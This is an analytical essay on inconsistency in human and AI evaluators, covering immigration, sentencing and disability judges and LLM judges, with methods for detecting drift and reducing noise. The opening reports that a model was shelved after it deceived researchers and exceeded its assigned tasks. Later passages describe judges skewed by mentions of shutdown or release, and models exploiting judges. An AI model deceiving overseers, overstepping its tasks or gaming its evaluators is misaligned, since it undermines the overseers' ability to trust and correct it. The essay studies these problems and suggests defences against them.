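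OpenAI made the opposite choice in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar New York Times report.

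The company evidently cancelled the launch of a valuable product because of its test results. But these reports do not give the pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether the mark had changed since earlier releases. A cancelled launch also makes news, while a model that passes because someone relaxed a threshold looks like any other release.

### The comparison with immigration judges

In AI evaluation, as in the immigration courts, an organisation with a stake in the verdicts chooses the evaluator. A developer that tests its own model usually picks the judge, the instructions and the pass mark. The twelve judges in Sunkavalli's study had similar correlations with human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, yet the most lenient scored the same essays 219 points higher on average than the strictest. A developer could therefore choose a lenient judge and truthfully report that its scores correlate with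 human scores about as well as other judges' scores do.

The comparison does not extend to fear of dismissal, because an AI judge has no career to protect and dismissing one model does not frighten the next. The developer does not need to frighten a model, because the developer can replace it or reword its instructions at will. The Justice Department, by contrast, needed many months and faced lawsuits to change who sat in its courts. The comparison fits human raters and testers better, because they can lose their jobs.

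AI judges can become more or less lenient depending on what their scores will lead to. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave three judges the same 1,520 answers and added a sentence about what would happen to the model that wrote them. In different versions, low scores would lead to retraining or permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to release to millions of users. The judges mostly became more lenient. In the largest shift, the share of a set of subtly harmful answers that DeepSeek-R1 marked as unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3% after a sentence about release. Its written reasoning never mentioned the consequences.

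That 9.8-point shift is the most extreme result in a large set of comparisons, and this judge's output was partly random, so the typical effect is smaller. The sentences threatened the model under evaluation, not the judge, so the experiment is better evidence that a prompt can bias a judge than that a judge fears for itself. Developers can avoid this bias by leaving the consequences out of the prompt.

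### Anchor items

To detect drift, a developer first needs anchor items, a fixed set of answers that evaluators will score again later. The set should include clear passes, clear failures and many answers near the pass mark, where small changes in an evaluator have the most effect. People should label the anchors before monitoring begins.

If anchors differ from ordinary answers, the shift measured on them can be too large or too small. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on anchors that Zhang and Yang selected partly for being sound or flawed, but only 0.11 stricter on a broader set. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the broader set. Developers should also avoid choosing anchors based on the judge's own verdicts. If every anchor is an answer the judge failed in a single run, some of those failures will have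 been due to chance, and the pass rate will rise on the next run even without drift.

The next step is to mix the anchors with live items, in the same format and without labels marking them as tests. Human raters may take more care if they know they are being checked. An AI judge that sees one item at a time has fewer clues about which items are tests, but an unusual layout or an old date could still distinguish the anchors.

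The judge should then score the anchors at regular intervals, and again whenever the developer changes the judge or its instructions. Li had the judge score one anchor for every five live items. Frequent scoring helps distinguish a worse product from a stricter judge, since a change in the product can't affect the anchors. In 60 simulated runs in which only the judge became harsher, a system with 200 anchors scored at Li's rate never attributed the drop in scores to the product. With 50 anchors and one scored for every 20 live items, the system made that mistake in 48 of the 60 runs, because the alarm for live scores went off long before there were enough anchor scores to show that the judge had changed.

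### Comparing paired verdicts

Suppose that an AI judge scores 400 anchors before and after an update:

| | Passes after | Fails after |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed before** | 184 | 16 |
| **Failed before** | 40 | 160 |

The pass rate has risen from 50% to 56%. Only the 56 anchors whose verdict changed are evidence of a shift. If the update had no effect on leniency, changes in each direction would be equally likely, so about 28 anchors would have moved each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from this:

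z = (40 − 16) / √(40 + 16) = 3.2

Chance would produce a split this uneven about once in 750 comparisons. Allowing for the margin of error, the rise is between about 2.4 and 9.6 points.

Comparing the two pass rates as if they came from different sets of answers would give a z of only 1.7, too low to rule out chance, because that test does not account for most anchors keeping their verdicts. The result also depends on the number of anchors. With 100 anchors and the same proportions, 10 verdicts would have changed in one direction and 4 in the other, giving a z of only 1.6.

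Scoring on a scale can reveal a shift with fewer items, because it shows how much each answer's score changed. Sunkavalli calculates that rescoring 20 essays would usually detect four of the five changes between versions. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

McNemar's test detects only a net shift in verdicts. If 28 anchors had moved in each direction, z would be zero, even though the update might have changed which answers the judge tends to rate as good. The developer should therefore also check whether the update changed more verdicts than rerunning the old version does.

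Zhang and Yang suggest that developers should not use a judge that gives more than half of all items the same score. If the ranking has changed by more than reruns would explain, developers should rescore the old items or keep the old judge. If the ranking has held but more than 10% of items have crossed the pass mark, developers should adjust the scores. Zhang and Yang set these limits by convention and partly after seeing their data, but then applied them unchanged to the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. That move required an adjustment, which reduced the share of items on the wrong side of the pass mark from 33% to a still high 19%.

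### Checking accuracy as well as the pass rate

A rise in the pass rate could mean that the judge has become too lenient or that it was previously too strict, and human labels can show which. In the example, the pass rate rises by 6 points whatever the labels are. If they support 30 of the 40 new passes and 12 of the 16 new failures, the update has corrected 42 mistakes and introduced 14, and accuracy has risen by 7 points. If they support only 10 of the new passes and 4 of the new failures, accuracy has fallen by 7 points.

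Anchors cannot reveal every problem, because they never change. If a model learns to exploit a judge, the judge will still score the old answers correctly but score the new ones incorrectly. Detecting this requires people to label a sample of recent answers.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks its AI judges against human ratings each week. The judges decide whether short explanations of recommended titles are good enough to show to viewers, and send rejected ones back to the model that wrote them. For the check, at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations, including some that the model rewrote to satisfy the judge. Netflix then calculates the share of bad explanations that the judge rejected and the share of good ones that it accepted. When tuning the judges, Netflix gives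 the first share three times the weight of the second, because viewers see any bad explanation that the judge accepts.

The system raises an alarm if an AI judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average human rater on either measure, or on how often it rejects explanations for the right reason. The limit loosens when raters disagree more, so a difficult week does not count against the judge. The looser limit could also hide a real decline in a week when the raters were careless. The judges stayed within the limits throughout a five-week trial, so the system has not yet caught a failure in live use.

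### Leaked anchors

Anchors lose their value if the judge or the evaluated model has learned the answers. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Qwen model recognised 29% of the proposals and the older one 12%. The gap between the two versions was larger on recognised proposals, but those were also older and better than the rest, so recognition may not have caused it. Asking a model whether it has seen an item doesn't work well. Gemma 3 reported recognising 36% of the proposals but could not support the claim.

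Developers can reduce the risk by keeping anchors unpublished and never using them to train models or tune rubrics. They can also hold some anchors in reserve. If a judge's accuracy rises on the regular anchors but not on the reserved ones, the regular ones have probably leaked.

Anchors also need replacing when the product or the standard changes. At the switch, the same version of the judge should score both the old and new sets, so that the developer can tell a change in the judge from a change in the anchors. If people's criteria have changed, the developer should add new labels and keep the old ones, so that it can measure the judge against both.

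### Control charts

Frequent checking creates false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated every week on independent data, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Li simulated the common practice of repeating such a test after every new anchor score and got false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

A simple remedy is a control chart, on which the developer plots the anchor pass rate at each check and draws limits three standard deviations either side of its normal level. If two runs of an unchanged judge disagree on about 24 of 400 anchors (6%), the difference between their pass rates has a standard deviation of √24 / 400, or 1.2 percentage points. The limits are then about 3.7 points either side of the first run, so a 6-point rise would fall well outside them. With weekly checks, these limits would give a false alarm in about 13% of years.

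A chart that looks at one check at a time can miss a small, lasting shift. Methods that add up evidence over time are better at finding these shifts, but some work much better than others. Li compared two of them on the change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Page–Hinkley test, which accumulates departures from the normal level, detected the change in 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on another. Li's own method works like a series of fair bets that the judge has changed. It raises an alarm when the bettor has 100 times the original stake, which is unlikely ever to happen if the judge hasn't changed. This method detected the change in 97% and 83% of runs, with false alarms in 3%, but it typically needed about 500 items.

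### What to record

To trace a shift, a developer needs to know what changed, so it should record the exact version of the judge, the full prompt, the settings, the raw score and the pass mark with each verdict. A model's name is not enough, because providers can point the same name at a different model. Old versions can also disappear. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli halfway through the study, and the regular check on a fixed set of twelve essays revealed it at once. Developers who use open models can keep their own copies.

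The record should include raw scores because moving the pass mark changes the pass rate even if the judge stays the same. If the pass mark was 70 in March and 65 in June, anyone with the scores can apply both marks to both months. The record should also show who approved each change and whether they had already seen the results. Finally, it should list every judge and model variant that the developer tried and rejected, because even a carefully monitored judge could have been the most lenient of a dozen candidates.

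## Ways to reduce inconsistency and what they cost

An organisation can make its evaluators more consistent by limiting their choices, having them compare decisions, or combining several verdicts on each case. Each method reduces only some kinds of noise, and several also change the average verdict.

### Sentencing guidelines

The US federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in November 1987, centre on a grid of 258 boxes. The judge scores the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record, and the box where the two scores meet gives a range of sentences. The top of the range is at most about 25% above the bottom. At first, judges could go outside the range only in limited circumstances, such as when the prosecutor agreed that the defendant had helped convict someone else.

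*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared judges who worked in the same place and received cases at random. The average sentences of two typical judges differed by 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, and by 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. The gap shrank by about a third in percentage terms but by only a fifth in months, because sentences grew longer.

The guidelines may not have caused all of the fall in disparity. Anderson and colleagues suspect that mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, which Congress introduced in 1986, contributed substantially. Disparity fell most in cases filed in 1988 and 1989, but the guidelines applied to only about half of those cases. In the most cautious comparison, which followed the same judges from 1986–87 to 1989–90, the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

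These figures compare judges' average sentences, so they measure only level noise. In the 1974 sentencing experiment, level noise accounted for only about a fifth of the variance. A narrow range should also reduce pattern noise, at least among judges who agree on the facts, but average sentences cannot show whether it did.

The guidelines also gave more power to prosecutors and the police. A prosecutor's choice of charge, or the quantity of drugs that an undercover agent offers to buy, can largely determine the sentencing range. In 1994, judges gave defendants shorter sentences for helping the prosecution in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania. Prosecutors must request these reductions, so some of the inconsistency may have moved from judges to prosecutors, where the public is less likely to notice it.

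The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and two years later it weakened appeal courts' power to enforce them. In *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, Yang (2013) used the records of more than 600,000 defendants to measure how differences between judges changed. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before the 2005 ruling and 5.3 months after the 2007 rulings. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, the gap between two typical judges grew from about 2.9 months to 6.0. The gap was 4.9 months in 1986–87, before the guidelines, but that figure comes from a study of different courts that used different methods, so the comparison doesn't show that disparity is now worse than it was then.

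This rise is better evidence than the original fall that binding guidelines work, because new mandatory minimums cannot explain it in the same way. But prosecutors may explain part of the rise. In the published version of the study, Yang (2014) found that they seemed to apply mandatory minimums selectively, depending on the judge. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, only 3% of federal trial judges preferred the mandatory guidelines, while 75% preferred advisory ones.

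### Peer review

Ho writes that administrative law has "shockingly little to offer as a proven remedy" for inconsistent officials. The strongest evidence for any remedy comes from a trial with restaurant inspectors, described in *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017). King County, Washington, randomly assigned half of its food safety inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, each spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored violations separately and then discussed their differences. Weekly meetings covered the rules that caused the most confusion.

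The pairs disagreed about 60% of the time. This rate isn't comparable with disagreement on a single yes-or-no question, because the model food code is almost 800 pages long and one visit gives a pair many chances to disagree.

The main test used more than 28,000 solo inspections. Peer review increased the number of violations inspectors found by 17% to 19%, mainly because those who had been reluctant to cite violations began citing more. This brought them closer to their colleagues and so reduced level noise. But Ho writes only that variability "appeared to decrease", so the effect on consistency is less certain than the rise in violations.

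Two inspectors visited each restaurant on the shared day, so in a five-day week participating inspectors lost about a tenth of their inspection capacity, plus the time for meetings. The county considered the results good enough to make peer review permanent.

Judges have tried something similar. In the 1960s, federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn met weekly to discuss sentences before imposing them. According to Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme, the Detroit judge Theodore Levin reported that these meetings affected a third of sentences. That doesn't show that the sentences became more consistent. The 1974 experiment found that judges with experience of the Brooklyn meetings were no more consistent than others, but they decided the experimental cases alone, so the experiment didn't test whether meeting about a particular case helps.

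### Training and feedback for disability judges

The Social Security Administration employs about 1,500 judges to hear appeals from people it has refused disability benefits. Starting around 2011, it retrained them, gave them software to compare their decisions with their colleagues' decisions, and reviewed about 99 cases from each of a few judges with unusual records.

GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) estimated the gap between the approval rates of generous judges (at the 95th percentile) and strict ones (at the 5th) for a typical claim. The gap narrowed from 50 percentage points in 2007 to 45 in 2015, though GAO could not determine whether the change was statistically significant. These figures slightly understate the improvement, because approval rates had moved closer to 50%, where judges have the most room to differ.

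The average allowance rate changed much more than the gap, falling from 70% in 2008 to 55% in 2015 by GAO's count. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2023), in *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment*, estimate that the new training lowered experienced judges' allowance rates by 2.1 points and that an individual review lowered a judge's rate by 4.5 points. The reforms and the arrival of stricter new judges together explained 28% to 36% of a 22-point fall between 2007 and 2015, while changes in the claims explained almost none.

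These estimates don't show whether the stricter decisions were more accurate. Among applicants whose claims could have gone either way, refusal roughly doubled the share who were working four years later, to 43%, but most still had no job.

The agency spent at least $11 million on reviewing judges' decisions in fiscal year 2016. It ran five kinds of review, some of which may have overlapped, and had never evaluated which worked. It cut back two of them that year because it needed the staff to help decide claims.

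An earlier attempt to supervise disability judges ended in court in the 1980s, when their association argued that a review programme violated their independence. Taylor calls inconsistency among agency judges a "landmine" that has already exploded under people who proposed tighter management. These judges work for an agency with an interest in the result, so a supervisor who corrects erratic decisions may also be discouraging expensive ones. The later reforms do little to dispel this suspicion, since the average fell three times as much as the gap did.

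### The dispute over asylum

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues oppose quotas for asylum grants because nobody knows the correct rate, a quota would go out of date as conditions in applicants' countries changed, and only about fifteen countries produce enough claims to calculate one. They also doubt that more detailed rules would help. Judges may disagree more about whether to believe the applicant than about what persecution means, and a more detailed definition can't resolve disagreements about credibility.

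"Refugee Roulette" proposes more careful hiring, regular training, more judges and law clerks, and government-funded lawyers for applicants who cannot afford one. It also recommends that more than one member of the Board of Immigration Appeals decide each asylum appeal and that they answer the applicant's arguments in writing. Officials with unusually high or low grant rates would discuss their differences and, if that failed to explain them, hear some cases together.

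In the study, training did not guarantee consistency among asylum officers. They began with a five-week course and then had four hours of training a week, far more than immigration judges received. Yet most officers in Region H were outliers on Chinese claims. They might have disagreed even more without the training.

Canada's refugee board had better results with feedback. When grant rates for applicants from one country differed by more than 30 percentage points between two regional offices, the board checked that both had current information and encouraged their decision-makers to talk to each other. The number of countries with such gaps fell from over ten to one or two. The evidence is a board official's account, and there was no comparison group. It also concerns differences between offices, which can shrink even if individuals in the same office still disagree.

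Panels of three judges would be expensive. In 2006, 215 immigration judges faced more than 300,000 cases a year, about 1,400 each. Having panels hear every case at the same pace would have taken about 430 more judges. Panels would also help least with the most divisive claims. If 80% of judges would refuse a claim, two judges deciding alone disagree 32% of the time, while two panels, voting independently and by majority, disagree 19% of the time. If judges are evenly split, two panels disagree half the time, as do two judges deciding alone.

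Appeals need fewer judges but cover only the cases that someone appeals. They can also add inconsistency, as the federal appeals courts did by sending asylum cases back at very different rates.

In *Learning to live with unequal justice*, Legomsky considers most of these proposals worthwhile but expects only marginal gains from them. Quotas and punishment for judges with unusual records could reduce inconsistency much more, but Legomsky thinks they are especially bad ideas because they would erode judges' independence. In Legomsky's view, sometimes "we simply have to learn to live with unequal justice".

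The two sides are closer than this suggests, since both reject quotas. Legomsky is more favourable to detailed rules, which the article lists among the marginal improvements. They mainly disagree about how much reform can achieve, and the disability judges' five-point improvement supports Legomsky. Sentencing guidelines achieved more without punishing judges, but they work by attaching numbers to facts such as the amount of drugs sold, and an applicant's honesty is much harder to quantify. The later history of the immigration courts also supports Legomsky's warning. Dismissals and rising denial rates left judges less room to disagree, but that is not evidence that they became better at recognising refugees.

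### Order, rubrics and reference answers for AI judges

Randomising the order of two answers requires no extra runs and stops position bias from favouring one developer, but the bias remains as noise. Judging each pair in both orders removes more of the bias. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and otherwise the pair is a tie. The small Qwen judge that changed 37% of its verdicts after a swap would then produce ties on more than a third of pairs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which showed no sign of position bias, the second run would be an ordinary repeat.

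Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of runs and produces fewer clear winners. It also doesn't remove occasion noise, the variation between repeated runs of the same comparison. Yorke's test of GPT-4.1 used both orders, and 21% of outcomes still changed when the test was run again.

A precise rubric mainly reduces pattern noise, because it specifies which qualities to consider and how to weigh them. Disagreement among people sorting a model's responses fell by more than half once they had written guidelines. The evidence for AI judges is mixed. The grader in *MKA*, which applied narrow criteria, agreed with people far more often than the one in *GDPval*, which compared whole pieces of work, but the tasks differed too much to attribute the whole gap to the criteria. An AI judge may also fail to follow its rubric. Gemma and Llama failed to do so when researchers reversed the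 criteria. A developer can check for this by reversing a few criteria and counting how many verdicts change.

Writing good criteria takes experts' time, and any mistake in the criteria affects every verdict. If a rubric omits something important, evaluators who would have noticed it may all ignore it, replacing some of their disagreement with a shared bias.

Reference answers help where a question has a right answer, because a judge that relies on its own knowledge tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. In the MT-Bench study of 2023, GPT-4 failed in 14 of 20 judgments on mathematics questions with the standard prompt, but in 3 of 20 when it first solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference. A judge's own reference cannot help with problems the judge cannot solve, so those need a reference from a more reliable source. For a poem or a business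 plan, a single reference may lead the judge to penalise good answers that take a different approach.

### Repeated runs

Taking the majority verdict of several runs reduces occasion noise. Suppose that a judge chooses between two answers and gives its usual verdict in 86% of runs. The majority of three runs will match that verdict if all three give it or if exactly two do:

0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 = 0.947

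If a single run gives the usual verdict 86% of the time, the majority of three runs matches that verdict 94.7% of the time, and the majority of five matches it 97.8% of the time. The third run is often unnecessary, because two runs that agree have already settled the majority. The first two agree about three-quarters of the time, so a developer who stops when they do needs only 2.24 runs on average.

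Yagubyan's judges started from almost the same point but improved much more slowly. The last column of the table shows how often the majority matched the verdict of all 50 runs.

| Runs | Expected match if every question is at 86% | Match in Yagubyan's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 94.7% | About 90% |
| 11 | 99.8% | About 95% |

The columns differ because 86.6% is an average over very different questions. On 14 of the 29, the judges' flip rate averaged only 2.9%, so voting had almost nothing to correct. On the other 15 it averaged 23.6%, and even 50 runs recovered the usual verdict less than 95% of the time. Some of these questions were almost evenly split, and a few such questions are enough to keep the average down. When a verdict appears in 55% of runs, it takes about 270 runs for the majority to match it 95% of the time. If all 15 questions had a flip rate of exactly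 23.6%, nine runs would have recovered the usual verdict 96% of the time.

Yagubyan therefore suggests running every question five to ten times to find the close ones, then running those 20 to 50 times. This makes sense if each verdict has its own consequences. A developer who only wants to rank two models can record the close questions as ties and spend the money on new questions.

Setting the temperature to 0 also makes verdicts more stable and takes less computation than voting, but it can hide how close a question is. A judge whose verdicts would split 55 to 45 at a higher temperature may give the same verdict every time at 0, although its preference is no stronger.

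Voting also cannot correct a mistake that the judge usually makes, and adding more runs makes the wrong verdict more likely. If a single run has a 14% chance of giving the right verdict, a majority vote of three runs has a 5% chance and a majority vote of five has a 2% chance.

### Panels of different models

A second model can correct the first only if the two make different mistakes. Three AI judges that were each right 86% of the time would be right 94.7% of the time by majority vote if their errors were independent, but real models share many errors. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes, and the same formula gives 1.7 for three of them. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few models, and even all nine together were essentially no more accurate than the best single judge.

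A panel is still useful to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. It also reveals questions where the answer depends on which model is used, such as whether to break a contract for profit. For important comparisons, Yagubyan recommends at least two judges from different companies.

The developer must also decide what to do when the panel splits. Sending every split to people could be expensive, since the three models in *When Rubrics Fail* split on 62% of pairs of health answers.

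### Protections against pressure

Methods that make evaluators more consistent can also make them easier to control. An agency that trains its judges to decide alike can use the same training to make them refuse more claims, and a developer with a single rubric can change every verdict by editing it.

The most direct protection is to separate evaluators from anyone who gains from the verdict. Taylor notes that Ramji-Nogales and colleagues want to move immigration judges into an independent court. Congress has not created one, so its effect is unknown. There is better evidence of the danger. After the 2018 quota, the same judges issued more removal orders in similar cases. An AI developer could give control of the AI judge, the rubric and the pass mark to people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch, but no comparable study has measured whether this works.

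The main reason to fix rubrics and thresholds in advance is statistical. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, and naming the variant before the test removes this advantage. Naming the judge in advance likewise prevents the developer from choosing the most lenient of several. Outsiders need proof that these choices came first, which the developer can provide by publishing the plan or giving an auditor a copy before the test. The drawback is that people often improve their criteria after seeing some answers, so the developer should grade a trial batch before fixing the rubric.

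Outside audits can find problems that an organisation has missed or ignored. GAO pointed out that the agency had not evaluated its disability reviews, and the agency agreed to do so. It is less clear whether audits make decisions more consistent. Officials attributed the narrower gap between disability judges partly to public and congressional scrutiny after a fraud scandal in 2011, but the new training and reviews began at about the same time.

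Publishing disagreement has been tried for longer, but publication alone has not made judges agree. TRAC has published individual immigration judges' asylum rates since 2006, yet the range in New York has not narrowed. Publication lets outsiders detect a change, but it can also help a government identify lenient judges. Developers can avoid that danger by publishing human raters' verdicts without the raters' names. AI judges don't need this protection, so developers can publish their verdicts in full, with the model version and prompt.

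Job security protects human evaluators from being fired over their decisions, but not from subtler influence. The Social Security Administration cannot tell its judges how to decide a case, but its training and reviews lowered their allowance rates. Job security also does not make evaluators consistent. The federal judges in the 1974 experiment had lifetime appointments and still disagreed widely.

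Job security can also protect people who should be dismissed. The 2011 scandal involved a disability judge who approved almost every claim, decided a disproportionate number from one lawyer, and later went to prison for fraud. The judge's extreme allowance rate was a good reason to examine the files, but an honest judge can have one too, so dismissal should require evidence of misconduct from the cases themselves.
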